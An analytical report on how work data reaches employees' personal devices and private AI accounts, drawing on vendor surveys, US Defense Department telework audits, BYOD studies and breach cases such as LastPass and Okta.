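The 2026 edition's data on AI chat comes from anonymised records of millions of users between October 2024 and October 2025, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Generative AI drives surge in workplace data breaches* (2026). Netskope found that 47% of people who used generative AI at work used personal AI apps. TechCentral.ie gives the previous year's figure as 78% and reports growing use of company-approved accounts. ITPro's *Generative AI data violations more than doubled last year* reports that the 47% includes people who use both company and personal accounts.

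Netskope's figures imply that the share of all workers using private AI accounts grew, even though the share among AI users fell from 78% to 47%. Netskope also reports that the share of workers using AI tools each month tripled to 15%, from about 5% a year earlier. Users of private AI accounts therefore rose from roughly 4% of all workers (78% of 5%) to about 7% (47% of 15%).

Netskope's count of data policy violations is a closer measure of work data left in private AI accounts than the use of those accounts alone. Netskope records a violation when someone sends sensitive data to an AI app against their employer's rules. The average organisation recorded 223 a month, and the figure for the top quarter was 2,100. The average is probably the median and can't be the mean, because a quarter of organisations at 2,100 would bring the mean to at least 525 even if the others recorded none. Regulated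 data, such as personal, financial or health records, made up 54% of violations. The count isn't limited to private accounts, and a company with stricter rules will record more violations for the same behavior.

Verizon's annual report on data breaches comes closest to an outside check, though Verizon sells security services too. National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026) reports that, in Verizon's 2026 edition, 67% of users reached AI services from work devices through non-corporate accounts, and 45% of employees regularly used AI on those devices. If the 67% refers to those regular users, about 30% of all employees used a private AI account on a work device, roughly four times the 7% calculated from Netskope's figures. The gap may come from differences in customers, dates or definitions of a user, and it is too wide for either number to represent employers in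 general.

According to Security Point Break (2026), Verizon also found that unauthorised AI use was the third most common non-malicious insider action in its DLP data, with four times the previous year's share. Employees most often submitted source code to outside AI models, followed by images and structured data such as tables. Research and technical documents appeared in 3.2% of the DLP policy cases. Unlike a count of accounts, these results show work data reaching AI services.

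A small group of people may account for much of this. *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026), by the internet infrastructure and security company Akamai, lists personal AI accounts among its five main risks. It uses data from LayerX, a browser security firm that Akamai bought. Akamai reports that the most active 5% of users had at least 144 conversations each and were more likely than others to upload files and submit sensitive data. Akamai sells controls for this kind of use, but if the pattern holds, the share of staff with a private AI account will be a poor measure of how much work data those accounts contain.

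Verizon's AI figures, like Digital Guardian's totals, come from computers that employers monitor. If a company blocks a chatbot on its laptops, an employee can type her question into the same chatbot on her own phone. The company would then log less private AI use, even though the text had still reached a private account.

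## The US Defense Department's telework survey and audits

Logs seldom show why someone copied a file. In August 2020 the Inspector General of the US Department of Defense (DoD), the department's internal watchdog, asked staff which of their own devices they were using for work and why. The office's *Evaluation of Access to Department of Defense Information Technology and Communications* (2021) reports the results. Its main explanation is that some staff used their own equipment because parts of the department weren't ready for remote work, but the published numbers only partly support this.

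### Who answered

The Inspector General invited 269,282 military and civilian staff to take the survey and received 56,057 responses, a rate of 20.8%. The questions covered 15 March to 26 August 2020. Of the 54,665 people who gave their telework status, 88.2% had teleworked full-time or part-time. Full-time telework rose from 6.2% to 55.8%. About two thirds of respondents had teleworked at least occasionally before the pandemic.

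About 34% of the invited civilians answered the survey, but fewer than 6% of the invited military personnel did. The inspectors also drew random samples from the armed services while inviting nearly everyone in the defense agencies, which handle matters such as supplies, audits and pay. They published unadjusted counts of responses. The Defense Logistics Agency, with about 24,000 employees, supplied 8,992 responses, and the Army, with well over a million people in the survey population, supplied 4,155. The totals are therefore a poor guide to the department as a whole.

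### What staff lacked and what they used

Of the teleworkers who answered, 79.2% had all the government equipment they needed at the start, 13.9% had some of it and 6.9% lacked what they needed. About 80% had every application they needed. File sharing was missing most often (5,922 people), followed by voice conferencing (4,939) and video conferencing (4,766).

The DoD Office of Inspector General also counted the equipment people had used for official work at home.

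| Equipment | Government-issued | Personal | What personal use shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop or computer | 43,428 | 9,172 | Access, and possibly a copy |
| Phone | 14,008 | 24,043 | Perhaps only calls |
| Printer | 642 | 9,666 | Probably a copy on paper |
| Monitor | 9,215 | 15,000 | No copy |
| Headset | 8,217 | 8,964 | No copy |

About 19% of the 48,228 people who teleworked had used a personal computer, and about 20% had used a personal printer. HP's figure for personal computer use among office staff working from home was roughly twice as high, at 37%. The inspectors didn't ask whether files stayed on the computers, what people printed or what happened to the pages.

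Many of the personal computers were within the rules. In spring 2020 the department approved Commercial Virtual Remote (CVR), a temporary version of Microsoft Teams that staff could open on their own computers and phones for unclassified work. The department also let staff connect their own monitors, keyboards and mice to government laptops, but explicitly excluded printers.

Thousands of people told an inspector general about something the rules appeared to forbid. Others probably kept quiet, especially as each invitation carried a unique code to prevent duplicate responses, and a cautious employee might have suspected that the code identified her. Staff were guarded even about harmless matters. About 9,300 of the roughly 22,800 people asked why they had changed their working hours chose "I prefer not to answer".

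The Inspector General expected the opposite bias, because people with technical trouble had more reason to respond. That would inflate the counts of missing equipment and perhaps of personal devices. Neither bias can be measured. The survey still has two advantages over the commercial ones. Its sponsor had no security product or insurance to sell, and published the full questionnaire with the number of people who chose each answer.

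### Did poor preparation push staff onto their own devices?

According to the DoD Office of Inspector General, staff "found their own alternative solutions", including personal laptops, printers and phones, because some of the department's services and agencies, called components, were unprepared. A 2006 pandemic plan and the department's telework policy had required components to test their systems and hold telework exercises. The inspectors interviewed technology officials at ten large components and concluded that six had not fully tested their ability to telework.

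The Army had never tested its pandemic plan. The Navy had found a shortage of network capacity in a bad-weather test but lacked the money to fix it. The other four components that were not ready were the Air Force and the agencies for contract management, finance and health. Among the components that were ready, the Marine Corps had begun moving to cloud-based office software in 2018 and had already replaced many desktops with laptops. The Defense Contract Audit Agency had upgraded or replaced its virtual private network (VPN) licences in December 2019, and 92.4% of its respondents had all the equipment they needed on the first day. The Defense Logistics Agency and the Defense Information Systems Agency had also tested their networks.

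The evidence for the Inspector General's explanation is strongest in the three big services. The Army was short of about 8,400 laptops. About 132,000 people in the Navy had no laptop and needed to take their office desktops home. The Air Force had about 250,000 laptops and phones when it began planning for 700,000 teleworkers. It told staff without government equipment to use CVR on their own devices, and the Army and Navy encouraged theirs to do the same. The shortage in these services led directly to the use of personal computers, but staff were following official advice rather than finding their own solution.

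The survey answers are harder to interpret. About 27,600 people gave one or more reasons for using personal equipment. Of these, 63% said the department hadn't issued them government equipment, 36% said their own was more convenient and 20% said it gave them a better network connection. However, the question covered every kind of equipment together. Someone with a government laptop and her own monitor could truthfully answer that she hadn't been issued the equipment, so the 63% doesn't measure how many people used a personal computer because they lacked a government one.

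Other answers suggest that lacking a government laptop was often not the reason people used personal computers. Only about 4,800 teleworkers had not used a government computer, so at least about 4,400 of the 9,172 people who used a personal computer had used a government one as well. Some who used both may have switched when a government laptop arrived, but only about 1,300 respondents reported receiving one after telework began.

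The same pattern appears in software. Of those who answered, 6,906 people (15%) had used tools that their component didn't provide, most often commercial video services such as Zoom. Among the people who used outside video services, 65% said that their component had given them all the applications they needed. If that share held for all 6,906, about 12% of the people with every application they needed used an outside tool, compared with 27% of those who lacked something. Lacking an application would then roughly double the rate, but most users of outside tools would still have had everything they needed. The most common reasons for using outside tools were slow government computers or networks and easier collaboration, and some people said that a supervisor or component had told them to use the tool.

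A comparison of personal device use in ready and unready components would test the explanation properly, but the Inspector General published no such breakdown. The published comparison covers technical problems, and its results are mixed. In the first two weeks, 74.8% of respondents at the Defense Contract Management Agency, which was classed as unready, had some or many problems connecting, compared with about 33% across the department. But the figure was only 22.4% at the Defense Health Agency, which was also classed as unready. Army respondents had slightly less trouble than average with voice and video.

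Some people dealt with a slow connection by changing their hours rather than their device. About 9,300 worked early in the morning or late at night because the network was better then, slightly more than the number who used a personal computer. Poor preparation clearly led some staff to use their own devices, especially where there was no laptop to give them, but it can't explain why thousands who had a government computer used their own anyway.

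### Complaints fell, but personal device use may not have

Technical complaints had dropped by August. The share of respondents with many problems connecting fell from 13.8% in the first two weeks to 2.8%, and the share with some or many voice and video problems fell from 29.0% to 11.5%. The Defense Contract Management Agency improved most clearly. At first only 4,000 of its 9,200 teleworkers could connect. It added 10,000 VPN licences and new software in May and June, and by July all its teleworkers could connect. The share of its respondents with many problems fell from 48.7% to 3.4%. The early and late percentages come from the same August survey, so the early ones depend on respondents' memory of March.

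The DoD Office of Inspector General attributes the improvement to better networks, new applications and the distribution of equipment. Equipment appears to have played the smallest part, because by the office's own counts much of it had not arrived by August. Among people who had lacked each item, the share still waiting that month was 9% for file-sharing software, 43% for government laptops, 69% for monitors, 85% for phones and 98% for printers. Only 52 people who needed a government printer had received one.

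This evidence does not show that personal device use fell, because the inspectors asked only once, in August, which devices people had used at any time since telework began. Someone who used a personal laptop for three days in March was counted the same as someone still using one in August. Use of personal computers may well have declined as the Navy bought about 100,000 laptops, but there was little reason for home printing to decline, since hardly anyone received an approved alternative. The department also extended its permission to use CVR, including from personal computers, until June 2021.

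The survey has no pre-pandemic baseline for printer use either. It asked how often people had teleworked before the pandemic but not whose printers they had used, so some of the 9,666 may have been printing at home for years.

### What the controls allowed

The DoD Office of Inspector General published a companion audit of security controls, *Audit of Maintaining Cybersecurity in the Coronavirus Disease–2019 Telework Environment* (2021), a day before it released the survey results. The audit covered one office each in the Army, Navy and Air Force, along with the Defense Logistics Agency, and is more relevant than the survey to the copying of work data.

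The auditors found that CVR had no safeguard to stop people storing controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified government information, on personal equipment. Policy barred some kinds of it from CVR altogether, including privacy data and certain technical information. The technical director responsible said that a block on personal computers would also have blocked government ones. His office instead watched for unusual activity, such as transfers of more than 700 files, so saving a dozen documents to a home laptop would not have set off that warning.

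CVR had a million users, who exchanged an average of more than 1.65 million messages a day. The auditors found that files could be copied from CVR to personal computers, but they didn't establish how many were, or how many messages contained controlled information.

The Defense Logistics Agency let people work on personal computers through a virtual desktop, and the system usually discarded the session afterward. The survey's count of personal computers doesn't separate these users from people who saved files to their own disks.

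The DoD Office of Inspector General also checked the paperwork of 153 teleworkers, sampled from 27,791. Nine (6%) had no approved telework agreement, the document that sets out a teleworker's security duties, and 15 (10%) had no record of the required training. However, 11 of those 15 came from an Army legal office with only 68 teleworkers. Weighting each office by its size gives estimates of about 7% for missing agreements and about 2% for missing training records. Some people without a record may have done the training, because the Air Force said that some staff had failed to save their certificates. All 45 people sampled at the Defense Logistics Agency had both an agreement and a training record, which fits the agency's reputation for preparation. The auditors didn't check whether people without training were more likely to use personal devices.

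### After the emergency

Some of the weak controls outlasted the first months of the pandemic. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Actions Taken to Implement Cybersecurity Protections* (2023) examined remote-access software at ten components and found that seven missed at least one required setting. Six of them left unused accounts open for longer than the 35 days allowed, which gives an attacker more time to find and use one unnoticed. Several had extended the limit early in the pandemic, while others had ordinary reasons, such as school staff being away for the summer. The Defense Contract Management Agency, where staff had trouble connecting in 2020, was one of three components with every assessed setting in place.

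Only one finding directly concerned personal devices. A task force under US Southern Command let people upload files from their own devices through its virtual desktop. Its administrators had blocked copying and pasting and believed this also blocked uploads. They corrected the setting during the audit. The main danger was that an infected file could enter the network, so the finding is not evidence that work data was reaching people's homes.

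A second audit that year, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Actions Taken to Protect DoD Information* (2023), covered collaboration tools, the applications people use to meet and share work online. Its press release, DoD Office of Inspector General's *DODIG-2023-079* (2023), reports that components had started using such tools without completing the required security steps. The Inspector General recommended that officials identify which tools were in use, which suggests that the department had no complete list. He also warned that the same risks would continue after the pandemic. The two audits' findings on controls support his warning, but the audits don't show how many staff were still working on their own devices.

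Poor preparation for telework can't explain every later case. Defense One's *Defense Digital Service directors used unauthorized tech tools, watchdog finds* (2024) describes two former heads of a team of technologists who exceeded their authority by waiving the department's rules, letting staff keep controlled information in unapproved cloud and collaboration software. The practice began in 2015, five years before the pandemic.

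In December 2025 the Inspector General published two reports on messaging. One concerned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had shared plans for a strike in Yemen in a Signal chat from his personal phone. WABE's *Hegseth put troops at risk by sharing sensitive plans on personal phone* states the Inspector General's conclusion in its headline and adds that Hegseth had the authority to declassify the material. A shortage of equipment is unlikely to explain his use of a personal phone, since a defense secretary can presumably have any government phone he asks for.

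The other was the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025), which reviewed the office's own work from March 2021 to October 2024 on messaging systems that the department doesn't control. Its recommendations included special training for senior officials and a clearer process for granting exceptions, according to DefenseScoop. It also recommended a department-wide assessment of how much staff use outside messaging services for official business. The government's public tracker of inspectors' recommendations lists the assessment as open. These later reports are about apps and cloud services, and no official audit since 2021 appears to have repeated the count of personal computers and home printers.

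## Studies of bring-your-own-device programs and interviews with staff

Employers with BYOD programs mostly rely on four controls to separate work data from private data: enrolment in mobile device management (MDM), a separate work container, a virtual desktop, and a check on the device before it connects. Each control blocks some kinds of copying but not others.

### How the controls work

To enrol a phone in MDM, an employee usually signs in with her work account and agrees to install a management profile. The profile contains a certificate that identifies the phone to the employer's server. The server then sends its rules, such as requiring a six-digit passcode and encrypted storage, and the phone reports whether it meets them. If she loses the phone, an administrator can send a command to erase it, which takes effect once the phone is online. Enrolment alone does little to stop copying,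 because she can still save a work attachment among her private files unless the employer also restricts the apps.

A work container restricts where an employee can open and save work files. When she taps an attachment in her work email, she can open it only in other work apps, and her private photo library and cloud backup can't reach it. A file in the container is on a personal device but not in personal storage, because the employer can delete it. She can still forward the attachment to her private address from the work email app unless a rule on the mail server blocks it.

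A virtual desktop keeps files off the personal computer if the administrator has set it up strictly. But an employee may still be able to take screenshots of it with her own computer, and malware on that computer could do the same without her knowledge. If the virtual desktop's web browser can reach the open internet, she can also use it to sign in to a private email or AI chat account and upload files.

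A device check happens when someone tries to connect. The employer's server checks details such as the operating system version and whether the disk is encrypted, and refuses or limits access if the device doesn't meet the employer's requirements. This makes exposure less likely, because the files go to better protected machines. However, if someone downloads a report in January and stops updating her laptop in March, the report is still on the laptop, which is now less secure.

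| Control | Copying it can stop | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| MDM enrolment | Little by itself, though the employer can erase the phone later | Saving to private apps, and any copies in a private backup |
| Work container | Moving files into private apps, photo libraries and backups | Forwarding files from the work email app |
| Virtual desktop | Saving and printing files at home | Screenshots, and uploads from inside the virtual desktop |
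| Check before connection | Downloads to a device that fails | Downloads to a device that passes |

None of these controls stops an employee from photographing the screen with another phone. A photograph is enough to copy a salary list or a page of a contract, but photographing a customer database would be very slow. The controls therefore mainly limit how much people can easily copy.

### A small survey of Australian employees

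Downer and Bhattacharya (2022), in *BYOD Security: A Study of Human Dimensions*, surveyed people in Australia whose jobs involved working on mobile devices. Of the respondents, 86.21% used the same applications for work and private purposes, and 31.03% had an employer that trusted staff to store data on their devices without supervision.

The two decimal places make these results look more precise than they are. The researchers targeted 250 participants, but their percentages fit about 35 people in the opening questions, 29 in the questions about daily use and 27 in the final part. If so, 86.21% is 25 people and 31.03% is nine. If the 29 were a random sample, the true share using the same apps could plausibly be between 69% and 95%, and the share whose employer trusted them to store data could be between 17% and 49%. The uncertainty is larger still because the researchers recruited people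 through social media and their own professional contacts. The survey is reasonable evidence that mixing work and private apps is common, but it can't be used to estimate a rate for Australia or to tell which industries do it most.

People can use the same app for work meetings and family video calls without saving a copy of anything. More worryingly, 65.52% of respondents said they let their web browsers save passwords, and browser synchronisation can carry a work password to a private account.

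The storage question comes closer to measuring copying, but most of its answers describe the employer's rules. Besides the nine people whose employers trusted them, three could store data under heavy monitoring, three could store only public material and six worked where the employer banned storage for everyone. Only two people (6.9%) chose the answer that staff had no permission but sometimes stored data anyway to finish tasks after hours. Downer and Bhattacharya conclude that about 59% of employees were storing work data on their devices. They appear to have counted everyone who had some permission, plus the two who described storage without it. That overstates the evidence, since someone with permission to store files may never have done so.

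The respondents' employers did more to keep attackers out than to keep work data separate. Almost 70% used anti-malware software, but only 20% could erase a device remotely and 6.67% used containers, which keep work files apart from private ones. If 30 people answered, those last two figures represent six people and two people. Some respondents may not have known which controls their employer used. Still, if these workplaces are at all typical, BYOD programs often let staff use their own devices with nothing on them to separate work files from private ones.

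### Doctors' own phones

Hospitals provide better evidence of copying, because researchers have asked doctors about particular kinds of files. *Smartphone Use and Security Challenges in Hospitals* (Kraushaar and Bohnet-Joschko, 2022) surveyed 343 doctors in specialist training in Germany between March and June 2022. It found that 98.3% had used a smartphone during clinical work in the previous six months, and only 4.5% of those users had a phone from their employer.

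About 77 of the doctors (22.4%) photographed medical documents such as X-rays, laboratory results and patient records several times a month or more. Only about 15 people in the survey had an employer's phone, so at least 62 doctors, or 18% of the sample, regularly photographed medical documents but had no employer's phone. A similar share, 23.0%, regularly took pictures or videos of patients.

Copying was nearly as common as access among these doctors, 30.9% of whom regularly opened clinical information systems on their phones. In HP's survey of office staff, access was far more common than copying. The kind of device may explain much of the difference. A doctor with a phone can photograph an X-ray and send it to a colleague in seconds, and may not think of the picture left in her photo library as a saved file.

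Many of these pictures and documents probably went through ordinary messaging apps. Of the 308 doctors who used their phones for professional communication, 72.1% never or almost never used a messaging service that complied with the GDPR. The sample may be biased, because invitations went out through professional contacts, associations and social media, and only 349 of the 611 people who opened the survey finished it. But the bias would have to be large for regular photography of documents to be rare among doctors.

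British hospital staff reported similar habits in a survey sent to all 2,107 doctors and 4,069 nurses at five UK hospital sites. Among the doctors, 64.7% used text messages to send colleagues clinical information about patients, and 46.0% used picture messages. Among the nurses, the figures were 13.8% and 7.4%. Most of the doctors (71.6%) also wanted a secure way to send this information, so many of them seem to have used ordinary messages because they had no better option.

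Kraushaar and Bohnet-Joschko suggest that hospitals could respond with a BYOD initiative. Nearly all the doctors surveyed were already using phones their employers hadn't supplied, so a program wouldn't need to bring many new devices into the hospital. It could give doctors a work camera app that stores pictures in a container and sends them straight to the patient's record, so that none are left in a private photo library. The survey didn't test whether doctors would use such an app.

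### The reasons staff give

In interviews, the most common reason staff give for using their own devices or getting around the rules is to save time. For *When Policy Meets Practice*, Barr and Randall (2026) interviewed ten doctors in specialist training in Ontario, Canada, all of whom used their own phones at work. One said that when patients arrive from another hospital with an X-ray that is on a disc but not in the local system, the team photographs the X-ray and sends the picture to the senior doctor, who can then see it quickly. Another estimated that sending a heart tracing by the approved route, through a scanner and hospital email, would take 20 minutes longer, and complained that logging in to a hospital computer between patients was too slow for a busy ward.

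These doctors did have hospital computers. The Defense Department's inspectors put much of the blame for personal device use on missing equipment, but the Canadian interviews suggest that the equipment staff have can also be too slow for the job. HP, which sells laptops, has also reported that slow repairs lead staff to use their personal computers.

The habits of senior colleagues influenced the Canadian doctors more than rules did. One doctor said nobody was really sure whether they could send a patient's initials or room number, and so did what the senior staff were comfortable with. Another dismissed the people who wrote the rules as out of touch for telling doctors, nearly all of whom owned iPhones, to use BlackBerry Messenger. BlackBerry closed the consumer version of that app in 2019, so some of these experiences may be much older than the article. The interviews also covered only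 one specialty at one institution, so they help explain why people copy patient data but can't be used to estimate how many do.

*Leveraging human factors in cybersecurity* (Pollini, Callari and colleagues, 2021) reports similar explanations from two hospitals and a healthcare software company. The researchers held focus groups with 16 people and interviewed 14 managers and staff representatives. Doctors and nurses sometimes worked under a colleague's login because logging out and in again took too long when a patient needed attention. Staff used WhatsApp to send each other pictures and scans of documents, and some set up temporary Wi-Fi hotspots for outside partners because getting official permission was slow.

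Pollini and colleagues also found reasons for rule-breaking other than time pressure. Staff outside the IT department downloaded and opened sensitive attachments on phones and tablets because they trusted the security of those devices too much. Training could help with that mistake, but probably not with a slow login. Some IT specialists broke rules because they were overconfident, and managers did so because they tended to think that security rules didn't directly apply to them.

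Questionnaire results from the same study suggest that the workplace matters as well as expertise. On the questions about mobile devices, IT specialists at the hospitals scored an average of 3.7 out of 5, below the 4.1 scored by non-specialists at the software company. Participants reported their own knowledge, attitudes and behavior, and the organizations' personnel departments chose whom to invite, which may have left out employees who often broke the rules.

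In February 2021, Deloitte surveyed 2,000 people of working age, and 19% said that IT security measures hampered their work at home. The most common reasons were lack of access to important data (32%), a ban on printing work documents on their own printers (24%) and a poor virtual private network connection (22%). If only the 19% answered the question about reasons, as seems likely, about 6% of all respondents lacked access to important data and about 5% were hampered by the printing ban. Both obstacles can lead to unofficial copying. For example, someone who can't open a file from home may email it to herself before leaving the office. Deloitte didn't report how many people had made such copies.

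Security measures bothered more people in 2021 than at the start of the pandemic. Deloitte's *Cyber crime*, which surveyed 1,500 Swiss residents online in April 2020, found that such measures made one in ten less productive, about half the 2021 share. By 2021, complaints about poor connections and limits on video meetings had become less common, while complaints about data access and printing had grown. Employers had apparently fixed some of the technical problems and tightened the rules.

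Both surveys also found a motive unrelated to finishing a task. In 2020, 26% of respondents said they were tempted to keep copies of valuable company data in case they lost their job or the company became insolvent, and 24% said so in 2021. The difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. These answers give some support to Digital Guardian's suspicion that employees were copying files because they feared layoffs. But they are much weaker evidence than actual copying would be, because many people who admit to being tempted will never act on it.

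Mahyoub, Matrawy and colleagues (2024), in *Cybersecurity Challenge Analysis of Work-from-Anywhere (WFA)*, studied how remote workers handle technical problems. They collected questionnaires from 46 people, mostly in Canada, between March and June 2022. Only 18% always contacted their IT department for help, and another 18% never did. Some fixed problems themselves or asked friends and colleagues, and one believed they usually knew better than the IT support team. That confidence may be unusual, since 65% of the participants worked in IT. But when staff solve problems without reporting them, the employer may not learn that an approved tool is failing until people are already using a personal one instead.

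In the same study, 28 of 44 people (63.6%) said they weren't allowed to use public file-sharing platforms such as Google Drive and Dropbox. Mahyoub and colleagues report that staff generally complied, but the correlation they give for this is 18.8, which must be an error because a correlation can't exceed 1. About 74% of Downer and Bhattacharya's respondents said they obeyed every policy, roughly 11% said they sometimes ignored a policy because it was a nuisance, and one person admitted to not following some of them. People who answer surveys about security may be more careful than their colleagues.

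### The privacy objection

The main objection to BYOD controls is that they give an employer power over something the employee owns. When an employee enrols her whole phone, her employer may be able to see a list of her apps, which could show that she is pregnant, religious or looking for another job. An administrator may also be able to erase the entire phone, including family photos she hasn't backed up. *BYOD Security: A New Business Challenge* (2016) adds that security software that is always active can restrict how people use their devices outside work. It also claims that most privacy laws require employees' consent before a company installs invasive measures on a personal device. But consent means little if the employee needs a phone for her job and the company won't provide one.

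Some staff feel that the controls invade their privacy. When Downer and Bhattacharya asked about this, 14.81% of respondents said yes, 37.04% said sometimes and 48.15% said not at all, which match four, ten and 13 of the 27 people surveyed. Of the four who said yes, two had MDM software on their devices. The researchers took the results as good news for companies considering MDM. They also suggested that Australians trust their employers more than Europeans and Americans do, but the survey is too small to support that comparison.

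This survey is also a poor way to measure refusal to enrol. Its participants were already working on mobile devices, so it would tend to miss anyone who had declined to join a program and stuck to an office computer. Downer and Bhattacharya cite earlier publications that reported resistance to MDM in Europe and America, but give no refusal rate. Even a refusal rate would need careful interpretation, because people can have other reasons to stay out. Staff at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, for example, worried about phone bills.

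General surveys of privacy at home don't answer the question either. In *Work From Home and Privacy Challenges*, Alashwali, Peca and Lanyon (2024) surveyed 214 people in the United States who regularly worked from home and found that invasions of privacy were common and made many of them uncomfortable. But the study mainly concerned work meetings, where a camera or microphone can reveal a person's home and family, so someone who dislikes being on camera at home may still not object to a work container on their phone.

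The usual reply to the objection is that a container limits what the employer can see. *Challenges of Security and Trust of Mobile Devices as Digital Avionics Component* (2016), which concerns phones and tablets in aviation, describes a design in which the employer controls only its own application and can't monitor what else is on the device, but it doesn't test any product. The reply is fairly convincing for containers, but much less so when the whole phone is enrolled.

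The same limit that gives employees more privacy can also weaken security, because the employer knows less about whether work data is exposed. In the aviation arrangement, the owner is responsible for updating the device and protecting it from malicious software. An employer that can't see the rest of the phone may not notice a malicious app that records the screen whenever someone opens a work document.

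How well the reply works also depends on whether staff believe it. Most people can't check what a management profile reports, and some may refuse a well-designed container because they have heard about employers erasing whole phones. Downer and Bhattacharya recommend that employers publish exactly what they monitor, when and why. They also suggest switching off the security software when people aren't working, which is harder to defend because phones can also be lost outside working hours.

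Controls that staff dislike could even increase uncontrolled copying. Among the respondents who felt that BYOD security invaded their privacy at least sometimes, about 36% (probably five of 14) said that employees tended to avoid some resources and data because of the security measures. The survey didn't ask whether these employees did without the data or asked a colleague to send it to a private account, which would put a copy out of the employer's reach.

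### Copying with and without a program

None of these studies compares how much work data staff copy with and without a BYOD program. A program may give staff more chances to make copies by letting more of them open work files on their own devices, but it may also replace private copies with copies in a container that the employer can delete. A survey that counted every work file on a personal phone would include both kinds of copy, so it could make a program that reduced private copying look unsuccessful.

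Comparing employers that have programs with employers that don't would also be misleading. A company may start a program because its staff already use their own devices, in which case copying would be high before the program began. A bank may have both stricter controls and more confidential files than a design agency. A fairer test would introduce containers to departments in random order, then compare downloads to unmanaged devices and emails to private addresses between departments that have containers and those still waiting for them. The researchers would also need to ask staff about photographs and private messages, because most of those wouldn't appear in the employer's logs.

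## Breaches that began on a home computer or personal account

The workplace studies track work data only as far as a personal phone or laptop. Investigators usually start from the harm and trace it back to the device or account where it began. Each of the four cases below traces back to a single employee. Two had taken work files home. In the other two cases, the intruder needed only a work login.

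### Aberdeen City Council

In November 2011 an employee of Aberdeen City Council in Scotland took four social services documents home to work on. They included the minutes of a meeting about a child and details of alleged criminal offences. The council had authorised her to use such data remotely, according to Local Government Lawyer's *ICO warns councils over home working by social services employees*. Her computer saved the documents in its "My Documents" folder, and a file transfer program automatically uploaded the folder's contents to a website. Information Age's *Worker's home PC uploaded child care data to the web, council claims* reports that she told the council she had bought the computer second-hand and that the program must already have been on it.

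The files went online between 8 and 14 November and stayed publicly accessible until 15 February 2012. Softpedia's *ICO Fines Aberdeen City Council for Serious Data Breach* reports that a council employee found them by searching the web for their own name and job title. The council removed the files within four hours of being alerted. In August 2013 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, fined the council £100,000, according to SCL's *Data Protection* (2013).

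The council's internal investigation traced the files to her computer, but how they got there is still uncertain. *Aberdeen City Council fined £100,000 after sensitive information exposed on the Internet* (Dissent, 2013) notes that the 39 pages of documents may have come from a council email account or a USB stick. This makes it hard to choose a narrow remedy, because a mail server rule or a block on USB sticks would each address only one of these routes.

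A council laptop would have prevented the breach by either route, as long as she used it, because the council would have controlled which programs ran on it. According to Softpedia, the council had no home working policy. A written policy might have told her to use a council machine. General advice to be careful would probably have failed, because she doesn't seem to have known that the upload program was there.

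### Nghia Hoang Pho

Nghia Hoang Pho, a developer at the US National Security Agency (NSA), took home what prosecutors called "massive troves" of highly classified information and kept it at his house in Maryland. In September 2018 a judge sentenced him to 66 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison for Willful Retention*.

Pho told the judge that he had taken the material to work from home and was trying to earn a promotion (Associated Press, 2018). His account fits his guilty plea, which was to keeping the information, not passing it to anyone, though a defendant has good reason to offer the mildest explanation at his sentencing. If it is true, his motive was much the same as that of an accounts clerk who emails herself a budget to work on at home.

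Keeping the material was a crime in itself, so prosecutors didn't have to prove that an outsider had reached it. UPI (2018) quotes John Demers, the head of the Justice Department's national security division, as saying that Pho's conduct over almost five years had put intelligence capabilities and methods at risk and made some of them unusable. Demers's statement doesn't identify anyone who obtained the files. But an agency presumably has to abandon a method once it can't be sure the method is still secret, so a copy at home can do serious damage even if nobody proves a theft.

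Employers' controls for personal devices would not have helped, because they apply only to devices that the employer has approved. The NSA could hardly have offered Pho a better official way to work at home either, since staff generally can't do highly classified work in a private house. It had to stop or detect the removal of material inside its own buildings, through software that blocks or records copying and printing, or through searches at the exits. Which of these would have worked depends on how Pho carried the material out. Even a control that only raised an alarm could have greatly reduced the loss, because he kept taking material home for years.

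### LastPass

LastPass makes a password manager, which keeps each customer's logins in an encrypted vault. In 2022 an intruder stole customer data from the company through the home computer of a senior DevOps engineer. DevOps engineers maintain the systems a company uses to build and run its software. According to TechFinitive's *LastPass Hack*, the engineer was one of only four employees with access to the decryption keys for the company's cloud storage.

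The intruder got into the engineer's home computer through a flaw in a media program. Packet Storm's *LastPass Says Employees Home Computer Was Hacked And Corporate Vault Stolen* identifies the program as Plex, but the only source for this is an anonymous person briefed on a private LastPass report. From the home computer, the intruder reached LastPass's own password vault and stole the keys to the company's backups and cloud storage, according to TechTarget's *LastPass breach tied to hack of engineer's home computer*. The attack did not require any customer files to be on the engineer's computer.

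The losses included customers' encrypted vaults and other user data. The Stack points out that anyone holding the vaults can try to guess the passwords protecting them for as long as they like, without connecting to LastPass again. The security researcher Wladimir Palant argues in *LastPass breach update* (2023) that the intruder might be able to decrypt company data without guessing any passwords if staff signed in to LastPass through their employer's login system. By his reading of the timeline, the theft affected everyone who had an active account between 20 August and 16 September 2022.

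The intruder used the senior engineer's valid login. LastPass admitted that its investigators at first had trouble telling the intruder's activity from the engineer's, according to Packet Storm. The company learned of the theft from Amazon, which ran the cloud storage and sent a warning when the intruder tried to do something the login didn't allow. A log that recorded only who signed in and which files they opened would have made the intruder's activity look like the engineer's normal work.

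Palant blames a lax policy that let an employee reach critical company data from a home computer. If LastPass had let only managed devices open the company vault, the intruder could not have used this route. But unlike the Aberdeen upload program, which had no particular target, the intruder probably picked the engineer because of those keys. Someone that determined might have looked for another way in.

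LastPass's fixes included replacing its most powerful credentials and helping the engineer secure the home network, according to MyTechDecisions. It also turned on a login check that requires users to match a number shown on the screen. This check stops people from approving a stranger's login by mistake, but it is much less useful when the malware is on the computer the engineer signs in on.

### Okta

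Okta runs login systems for other companies. The cause of its 2023 breach is the clearest of the four because its chief security officer, David Bradbury, published the chain of events in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (2023). An employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in Chrome on an Okta laptop. The username and password of a service account (a login meant for software instead of a person) had been saved in that Google account. The service account could view and update customer support cases.

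The laptop was a managed device, and the employee may never have decided to copy anything, because Chrome can synchronise saved passwords automatically.

Nobody has proved how the intruder got the password. Bradbury says the "most likely" explanation is a break-in to the employee's personal Google account or personal device. Krebs on Security (2023), a security news site, went further than Bradbury by narrowing this to the personal device. After an outside forensic firm reviewed the incident, Okta reported that its own conclusions had not changed.

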